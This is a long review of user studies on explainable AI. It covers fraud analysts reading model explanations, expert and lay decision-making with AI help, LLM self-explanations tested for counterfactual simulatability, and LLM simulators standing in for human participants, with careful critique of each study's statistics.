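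An analyst checks the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the device and location the order came from, and the card's history. They then approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. Analysts have to work quickly as well as make correct decisions.

The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both experiments used LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree models) or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for tree models) to explain its scores. Each explanation showed analysts the six features that had affected the score most, in green if they lowered the risk and in red if they raised it.

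### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three analysts review 1,300 past payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well.

| Shown to analysts | Payments | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
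| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |

The score made analysts faster but less accurate. With the score alone, they were barely more accurate than if they had approved every payment, which would have been right half the time. Accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points higher with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% threshold that Jesus and colleagues used instead of the usual 5%. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change how long analysts took.

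The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, explanations from LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their features. One feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations, and analysts gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them decide faster.

### A more realistic repeat

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model, explanation methods and analysts, but new payments. They thought the original design differed too much from the real job.

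| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate among reviewed payments |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and error rates | Money lost |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Control explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features |

The control explanations served as placebos. One kind listed features chosen at random, and the other listed details unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address. If real explanations help no more than these, their content adds nothing.

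To measure the money lost, Amarasinghe and colleagues defined percent dollar regret:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

The researchers value a legitimate $100 payment at $400 if the analyst approves it, counting $100 now and $300 from the customer's future purchases. If the analyst declines it, the researchers assume a 50% chance that the customer completes the purchase another way and a 90% chance that the retailer keeps the future business. The expected value is then $50 + $270 = $320, so declining it costs $80.

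If the same payment is fraudulent, declining it costs nothing. Approving it costs $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper's formula adds this cost as a negative number, apparently a misprint, since it would make missed fraud count as a gain.)

Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, one of which is fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 9 × $400 = $3,600. An analyst who makes one mistake is right 90% of the time whichever mistake it is, but the regret is 80 / 3,600 = 2.2% for declining a good payment and 300 / 3,600 = 8.3% for missing the fraud.

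The researchers assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly, so an escalated payment adds no regret. It adds ten minutes to the decision time instead.

### No evidence that explanations helped

| Shown to analysts | Percent dollar regret | Average time | Correct decisions | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 2.2% |
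| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 1.6% |

No explanation method significantly changed regret, accuracy or the share of payments escalated, compared with showing the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed analysts down by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Regret and accuracy were similar when analysts saw random or irrelevant features instead of the real explanations.

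Accuracy would have been a poor guide here. Analysts using LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, though neither difference was significant. Someone who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would have let through all the fraud.

The times depend heavily on the ten-minute penalty. Without it, the score saved analysts about 6 seconds per payment rather than 28, because most of the saving came from fewer escalations. Every kind of explanation, including the placebos, then added between 4 and 15 seconds, presumably because analysts took time to read it.

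Even so, analysts felt better informed. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the details alone and 24% with the score, and real explanations added at least 10 points more. Placebos did not raise confidence like this. Analysts rated the available information much lower with placebos than with the details alone, although they still had all the details. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but this made no visible difference to their decisions.

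In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details stood out.

The test was too small to rule out an effect. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, so each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments. Analysts caught 49.3% of these with the score alone and 38.4% with TreeSHAP. An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 5, so TreeSHAP is unlikely to have greatly improved fraud detection but may have made it considerably worse.

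### Why the results differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call their conclusion "drastically different" from the earlier one. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but the 2021 paper reports that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The results of the two experiments differ more clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in 2022.

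The lower fraud rate explains part of this. Analysts approve most payments, which is right more often when 15% of payments are fraudulent than when half are. If the analysts in 2021 had caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of good payments at a 15% fraud rate, they would have been right 77% of the time with the details alone and 78% to 80% with explanations. The 2021 finding that analysts decide best without the model therefore depends on the artificial fraud rate.

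But the same calculation gives only 72% for the score alone, so explanations would still have looked helpful. Switching to percent dollar regret does not remove their advantage either, at least if fraudulent and legitimate payments are about the same size on average, so the analysts' decisions must also have changed.

| Shown to analysts | Fraud caught, 2021 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Good payments blocked, 2021 | Good payments blocked, 2022 |
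|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 35.9% | 48.6% | 15.7% | 18.7% |
| Details and score | 25.0% | 49.3% | 19.6% | 12.0% |
| Score and LIME | 27.0% | 38.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 31.1% | 38.4% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 40.5% | 12.7% | 12.1% |

The biggest change was in the condition with the score alone, where analysts caught twice as much of the fraud in 2022 as in 2021 and blocked fewer good payments. Explanations may have looked useful in 2021 mainly because analysts did so poorly with the score alone. Those poor results came from only 200 payments, so they may be partly due to chance. The score may also have misled analysts in 2021, because a score that fits the real fraud rate will understate the risk in a sample where half the payments are fraudulent. In 2022, analysts could escalate doubtful cases, and they had already practised in the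 earlier experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all these things at once, so it is impossible to tell from their data how much each one mattered.

Analysts in both experiments also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the details alone, so they may have become faster with practice rather than because of the score. In 2022, they saw TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by then the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

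### What it costs to test with professionals

The analysts' time was a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Excluding the ten-minute penalties, the 3,500 decisions in 2022 took about 45 hours, or 15 hours per analyst, not counting questionnaires and interviews. But in 2021, even reviewing 200 payments per condition had to be balanced against the analysts' other work.

Access is harder to get for a test with professionals. Jesus and colleagues needed a company willing to share its payment records, working model and staff, and the retailer that agreed did not allow them to name it. They could not alter the model, so they could only test explanations that can be produced for an existing model. They also needed payments old enough for the retailer to know which had been fraudulent.

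Money cannot easily solve the shortage of participants, because the three analysts were all that were available for this system.

### What three analysts can show

Amarasinghe and colleagues had too few analysts to give each condition its own group, so they assigned payments to conditions at random, and every analyst worked in every condition. The slowdowns remained when they used a regression to adjust for payment size and differences between analysts.

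This supports a conclusion about these three analysts, but it is much weaker evidence about fraud analysts in general. The regression corrects for one analyst being slower than another, but it cannot show how a fourth would react to explanations. If explanations slowed down half of all analysts and sped up the other half, three analysts chosen at random would all react the same way one time in four, however many payments they reviewed.

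Amarasinghe and colleagues reply that their experiment reflects the real setting because it included every available analyst. That is a good answer for the retailer, which needs to know whether explanations help its own staff, but it is weaker support for the paper's broader conclusion that researchers should design explanations for specific uses instead of relying on general-purpose methods.

Experiments with professionals also need a control. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors predicted better with the system than without it, but none of them saw the model's warnings without explanations, so the explanations may have added nothing.

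Amarasinghe and colleagues also argue that results from simplified tasks and lay participants, including those in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiments, do not carry over to real use. The two fraud experiments do not test this claim, because both used professionals. They show that the fraud rate, the measure and the comparison condition can change a result even when the participants stay the same. Researchers who test lay people can also use realistic error rates, weigh mistakes by their cost and include placebo explanations. But lay people lack the analysts' knowledge of what fraud looks like, so researchers need to know how much expertise changes people's response to an explanation.

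### The same explanations for lay people and experts

Giving experts and non-experts the same task is the most direct way to compare them. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) did this with 136 people who identified birds in photographs. A test beforehand separated 83 experts, who averaged 84%, from 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Participants named each bird, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The AI was right about six of the twelve birds. Its explanations, which were either a one-sentence description or three similar photographs, were also wrong half the time. One description, for example, wrongly gave a cerulean warbler a grey head.

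When people first answered wrongly and the AI was right, a correct explanation did more to persuade non-experts to switch than it did to persuade experts. When the explanation consisted of similar photographs, its correctness made a clear difference to non-experts and almost none to experts. When people first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, experts who read descriptions were more likely than non-experts to keep their answer. A test with only non-experts would therefore have exaggerated how much a faulty explanation matters to experts. The gap between the two groups might be wider with ordinary web recruits, because the researchers tried to recruit only people who already knew something about birds.

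*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Everyone diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, with and without an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a GradCAM heatmap, similar photographs or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

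The two groups had different tasks, however. Lay people decided whether a mole was a melanoma or harmless, while physicians named up to three possible diseases from a long list. The table shows how accuracy changed with the AI's help, counting only the physicians' first choice.

| | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Change with prediction only | +4.8 points | +25.8 points |
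| Change with written explanation | +7.7 points | +17.7 points |
| Effect of wrong AI predictions | 15 to 21 points lower | Little or no change |

Written explanations had the largest average benefit for lay people and the smallest for physicians, though for physicians the difference from bare predictions was not significant. Lay people followed the written explanations whether they were right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong, compared with a rise of 8.6 and a fall of 14.6 for bare predictions. On these figures, written explanations improve lay people's accuracy more than bare predictions only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, and in the experiment it was right 83% of the time.

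Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians from the AI's mistakes. In Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis already in mind, while a lay person may use the explanation to form one. This is plausible, but the physicians were also right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so believing a wrong prediction could not make their results much worse.

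To separate expertise from the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", defined as never being right when the AI was wrong. But this measure also counts people who ignored the AI and reached a wrong diagnosis on their own, which students would do more often on such a hard task. Even among the physicians, the deferential share rose by 19 percentage points with written explanations when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis.

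*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also tests both lay people and experts, but its 104 lay participants played blackjack while its experts did a real task from their own field. If the two groups respond differently, the reason could be either their expertise or the task.

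## Explanations written by language models

In the dermatology experiment, lay people tended to follow GPT-4V's written explanations whether the AI was right or wrong. Readers who are puzzled by a heatmap or a weight of −0.18 at least know that they have not understood it. Prose from a language model seldom puzzles them. It gives reasons that sound like a person's, and it would read just as smoothly if those reasons had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats readability, faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests.

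Researchers usually get explanations from a language model in one of two ways. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then gives its answer. In post-hoc prompting, it answers first and then justifies the answer. One might expect chain-of-thought explanations to reveal more about how the model reached its answer, because it writes them before it answers.

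### Predicting answers to related questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues had people predict the model's answers to related questions, because an explanation can give away the answer to the original question. They called this measure counterfactual simulatability.

In their main example, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim, that they do not commonly eat pork and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave the reader a wrong idea of the model.

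The test has three steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes several related yes-or-no questions.
2. People decide which answer the explanation implies for each question. If it implies none, the researchers drop the question.
3. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the ones people expected.

Two measures come out of this:

precision = questions the model answered as people expected / questions for which people could infer an answer

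generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose the Casablanca explanation leads to four questions, about pork belly, pepperoni pizza, whether many restaurants in Morocco serve ham, and whether Casablanca has an airport. The explanation implies nothing about the airport, so only the other three questions count. If GPT-4 answers the pizza and ham questions as expected but not the pork belly question, precision is 2/3.

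One of the similarity measures Chen and colleagues used to calculate generality is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of different words across the two, ignoring words like "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" share three words out of seven, a similarity of 0.43. If the ham question shares no words with either, the average similarity over the three pairs is 0.14, and generality is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. Readers can infer the model's answers to a wide range of questions from an explanation with high generality, but those inferences may be wrong. In the experiments, generality and precision were almost uncorrelated.

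Participants did not always agree on what an explanation implies. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some participants thought they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it would compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told participants to report only what follows from the explanation, using common knowledge to fill gaps. This makes the answers more consistent, but it measures what a careful reader would conclude rather than what an ordinary user would guess.

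The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly on a qualifying exam. On general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Chain-of-thought explanations were not clearly better than post-hoc ones. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

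The measure can detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But they did not test how well people predicted the answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a person who knew the facts might have predicted many of the follow-up answers unaided.

People also rated each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. The correlation between plausibility and precision was between 0.01 and 0.02, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict. The near-zero correlation probably understates the relationship somewhat, because each explanation's precision was based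 on only about six questions, and that much noise would hide a weak relationship.

### Longer answers

A reader's prediction of a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into separate points and checked how many of them held for a new input. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explains that a summary should include the key event, its summary of a new article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics should mention the ceremony. Precision is the share of such points that appear in the new output.

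| Task | Kind of explanation | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical suggestions | Post-hoc | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill, such as summarising, better than they can describe how they apply knowledge. Medical advice can also change completely with one new detail. A model might advise someone who gets chest pain during exercise to warm up properly. If the person then mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model might advise them to stop taking it, and the explanation of the first answer would not have indicated this.

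Part of the gap comes from the method, because GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, and it split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. The high score for news may not mean much, since almost any competent summary mentions the key event and a reader would expect it to without an explanation.

Six students from a language-processing laboratory at Columbia University did the checking, three for each task. They marked which points appeared in each input and output, but did not have to predict anything. The figures therefore measure how consistent the model's behavior was with its explanations, but not what a reader would learn from them.

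### Before and after reading GPT-4's explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions twice, first without its explanation and then with it. Neither of the two earlier studies made this comparison. The volunteers were university students with good English, and 18 of them described themselves as very familiar with language models. Only two knew much about research on explanations.

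In each trial, participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed the robot's answer to the follow-up and briefly explained their guess. The instructions stressed predicting the robot's answer rather than giving their own. Participants could not skip questions.

One question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up question was whether you could if someone modified the Oscars to have the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In the second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's reasoning, which was that pins have specific dimensions and weights, that Oscars serve a different purpose and that the game would probably damage them. The first reason suggests that GPT-4 would now answer yes, because the modified Oscars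 have the right dimensions and weight, but the other two suggest that it would still answer no. A reader can therefore understand the whole explanation without it helping them predict GPT-4's answer.

Hong and Roth started with 50 questions and produced follow-ups in seven ways, using three language models and four kinds of edit. Each row of the table covers 100 answers per phase.

| How the follow-up was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
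|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changing a condition so that the answer should reverse | 36% | 40% |
| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthening or weakening a word such as "all" or "often" | 82% | 84% |
| Overall, as reported | 61.4% | 63.4% |

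The overall gain of 2 percentage points amounts to about 14 more correct answers out of 700. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. The gain is smaller than one standard error, and a rough 95% interval runs from −3 to +7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The answers were not independent, which could make the true uncertainty larger or smaller. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, as do answers about follow-ups to the same question, and this usually increases the uncertainty. But participants apparently saw the same questions in both phases, and comparing each answer with its earlier version can be more precise. With that method, a net gain of 14 would be statistically significant only if at most about 50 of the 700 answers had changed between right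 and wrong. Hong and Roth do not report how many changed.

Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though their accuracy hardly improved. But participants always answered first without the explanations and then with them and, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, no control group answered twice without them. Some of the extra confidence, and some of the small gain in accuracy, may therefore come from answering again.

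According to the participants' notes, explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had left vague. One explanation relied on the phrase "if all conditions align", and a participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would still think that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 under different conditions. A persuasive detail also led some people to abandon a correct guess. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so it would judge police officers to be in danger.

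Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans", but the data do not support "consistently" for humans. They are more careful when discussing the results, where they call the improvement modest and uneven and acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably. The clearest result is the rise in confidence.

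### Why the model judges gained more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, a weaker judge (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and a stronger one (GPT-4.1). Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for the weaker judge and 0.15 for the stronger one, averaged over explanations from three models.

Most of this gain comes from a difference in the rules. The model judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong answer. The table shows their figures for GPT-4's explanations, averaged over the seven kinds of follow-up.

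| | Weaker judge, without → with | Stronger judge, without → with | People, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 53% → 84% | 65% → 82% | 100% → 100% |
| Correct when answering | 84% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 61% → 63% |
| Correct out of all questions | 44% → 74% | 55% → 72% | 61% → 63% |

With explanations, the judges answered many more questions, but their accuracy on the questions they answered rose by only 2 or 3 points. The explanations were still useful to them, because they kept up this accuracy on questions they had previously declined. If they had tossed a coin whenever they declined, the gains would have been about 15 points for the weaker judge and 9 for the stronger one, still much larger than the gain for people.

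The judges' answers were also poor predictors of individual people's answers. On the questions that people had seen, the models' predictions matched people's predictions 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Random guesses would match about half the time.

### Asking readers which explanation they prefer

Many researchers only ask readers which of two explanations is better. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 Prolific participants to compare explanations of why an AI had marked online product reviews as fake or genuine. For each of six reviews, one explanation was a set of highlighted words and the other was a short account written by ChatGPT.

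One review praised a bath toy in general terms. According to the written explanation, the reviewer claimed to have bought it as both a daughter's Christmas present and a son's birthday present, as if someone had combined two reviews. The highlighted version coloured individual words by how much they counted towards the verdict, but gave no reasons.

Participants strongly preferred the prose to the highlighting. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (prose much better), the average ratings were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with decisions, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for taking less mental effort. Ratings of the first five qualities had correlations between 0.87 and 0.99, so participants seem to have expressed much the same general preference five times.

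This is good evidence that lay readers find prose easier and more convincing in this setting. One participant asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining why those words were relevant.

Participants preferred the prose when rating which explanation had helped them make a better decision, but the researchers did not test whether it improved their decisions. ChatGPT also labelled all six reviews correctly, so no participant saw a persuasive explanation for a wrong label.

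The experiment also cannot show which explanation was more faithful. ChatGPT labelled the reviews and wrote the prose explanations, while a different classifier produced the highlights. Naveed and colleagues had also interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and instructed ChatGPT to explain its verdicts using the signs these people had mentioned. The prose explanations were therefore likely to match readers' own reasons, regardless of what had led ChatGPT to its verdicts.

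Naveed and colleagues accept that they did not test faithfulness, and argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for making sense of an AI's decision. Faithful highlights that nobody can interpret may also give people a false sense of understanding. This is a fair criticism of highlighting, but it does not make unfaithful explanations safe. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that danger, and recommend testing whether an explanation fits both the model and the evidence about the case.

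*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining why a model is unsure whether a claim is true. The method finds passages in the evidence that agree or conflict and has the model describe how these affected its certainty. For each of 40 claims, twelve participants from Prolific ranked three explanations, two from versions of the method and one from an ordinary prompt.

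Two of the three explanations that participants ranked were Sun and colleagues' new versions, so random ranking would have put one of them first 67% of the time. The actual figure was 67.8% for overall quality, almost exactly chance, 73% for helpfulness and 76% for avoiding repetition. Sun and colleagues describe this as about twice as often as the ordinary prompt, but random ranking would also give that ratio. The results suggest a modest advantage at most, and the participants agreed only moderately or poorly with each other.

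Readers slightly preferred the version that did worse on faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the text and checked whether explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's certainty more often than the words that did not. Explanations from the ordinary prompt mentioned the words that changed its certainty less often than the others. Both new versions did somewhat better. The better one forced the model to attend to the selected passages, and Sun and colleagues suspect that this made its prose less natural because some of the passages were fragments.

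### The same kind of explanation in a decision

Members of the same team then tested whether such explanations change what people do. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), they gave 208 lay participants eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two pieces of evidence the participants could open. The AI was right about half the claims. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use its verdict or do more research.

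One group saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another saw explanations of its verdict, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
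| Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Evidence documents opened | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The last row gives the share of participants who opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues found that the explanations did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The difference between the top two rows, which reflects how well people told good advice from bad, was 37 to 39 points in every group. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

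The ratings were more favourable, and people considered both kinds of explanation more helpful than the restatement. But the restatement only repeated information already on the screen and still got 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, which makes a rating of about 5 for a written explanation much less impressive.

The explanations may have made so little difference because participants could also read the evidence. Participants without a real explanation read more of the evidence, and those with one often relied on it instead of reading a document. Some used the explanations to check the AI, and one reported spotting errors in its logic. Others found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. For a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, the evidence included the headline of an article debunking it. The explanation presented the headline as evidence against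 the claim, then presented part of the same headline as evidence for it because the wording was similar.

### Following a model's written reasoning

Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers read these to monitor the models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines what an observer can justifiably infer from this text. Computers cannot mechanically check reasoning in ordinary language, so the paper uses artificial school mathematics problems whose known structure lets a program find where and why the reasoning goes wrong. As its title indicates, a right answer can follow invalid reasoning, which a reader who checks only the answer and the general sense of the text would miss.

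That experiment tests the reasoning, not whether people can follow it. Chen and colleagues did have people read step-by-step reasoning, but it was only a few sentences long. Lay people who can follow a few sentences may not be able to follow several pages, and testing this would require having people read reasoning of that length.

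## Language models in place of lay participants

Having people read several pages of a model's reasoning would be slow and expensive, and even a short study costs enough that most compare only a few kinds of explanation. Some researchers therefore give the participant's task to a program, either a small model trained for that task or, more recently, a language model given much the same instructions and examples as a person.

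### Trained agents as a first filter

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed SimEvals, a method for choosing which explanations to test on people. For each kind of explanation, they train a small model, the agent, on what a participant would see (such as a row of a table with its explanation) and the correct answer to the study's question. The agent then answers the same question about new cases. If it does much better with LIME's explanations than with none, those explanations contain information that helps answer the question.

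They tried this with three tasks. The first was forward simulation, where they compared the agent with Hase and Bansal's students. The second was to judge whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. The third was to judge whether the training data contained a planted fault, in which the average age of 38 replaced the real ages of 10% of high earners. For each of the last two, they recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per condition. The table shows the agents' results in the largest version of each test for all but one method.

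| Question | Shown | Trained agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model output? | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Will the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Does the data contain the fault? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | No explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% |

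When an explanation helped the agent much more than the alternatives did, it also helped people most. Small differences between agents did not reliably appear in people. On the second question, the agent scored 5 points higher with SHAP than with no explanation, but people scored 7 points lower. Chen, Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on statistically significant differences between agents, and not to use an agent's accuracy to predict how well people will do.

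The comparison with Hase and Bansal is weaker than it looks. The agent saw the explanation of the item it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal's controls did not allow, so it could learn to get the answer by adding up LIME's weights. The human figures also appear to be Hase and Bansal's averages for tabular data, which combine results from forward and counterfactual tests.

An agent is also harder to mislead than a person, because it learns to discount misleading cues when it is trained on the correct answers. A positive SHAP score for a feature does not mean that increasing the feature will raise the output, but a reader could easily assume so. With SHAP, people answered the second question correctly less often than chance. SimEvals can therefore show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people will find it or that the explanation won't mislead them. Chen, Johnson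 and colleagues say they want to "inform, not replace" studies with people.

### ConSim's three phases

An LLM simulator is a language model that takes the place of the human participant in a simulation test. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues used such simulators to compare ways of explaining text classifiers through concepts, which are patterns inside the network. They mostly described each concept by the words that activated it most. One of their classifiers reads short biographies and outputs the person's profession. The full version of the test has three phases:

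1. In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task, the list of professions and the concepts that matter most for each one.
2. In the learning phase, it sees 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new biographies, without explanations.

As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifier was wrong about half of the biographies.

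In the paper's example, two concepts mattered for the label "dentist". One consisted of dental words such as "dentistry" and "tooth", and the other of Indian names and places such as "patel" and "delhi". A good explanation should reveal that the classifier associates Indian names with dentists, because nobody would guess this from the job title. A simulator that took this association into account might predict "dentist" for a physician in Delhi.

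But a simulator could also ignore the concepts and work out the person's profession. To prevent this, Poché and colleagues ran further tests with the class names hidden, so that "surgeon", for instance, became "Class_0". If the explanation links Class_0 to "neurosurgery" and "surgical", the simulator can infer that a biography of someone who operates on knees probably belongs in that class.

Testing 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and prompt with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7, a tenth of the price of one GradCAM study with 50 people in HIVE. Poché and colleagues ranked the methods by how often each one beat the others under the same conditions. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which breaks the network's activity into parts that only add up, came first. Sparse autoencoders, which describe each text with a few active concepts out of many, tied for second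 with independent component analysis. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition (SVD), which compress the activity into as few dimensions as possible, ranked below giving the simulator no explanation.

NMF also ranked first in a smaller set of tests with two Gemini 1.5 models. The bottom of the ranking is less certain, because in those tests principal component analysis did slightly better than no explanation with all three simulators.

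Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking. They cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that language models can stand in for people. That study had seven language models repeat a published experiment. In the original experiment, people saw explanations of an app's verdicts on whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe, then rated the explanations, predicted further verdicts and said how confident they were. The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions. All seven did best on the prediction questions and worst on confidence.

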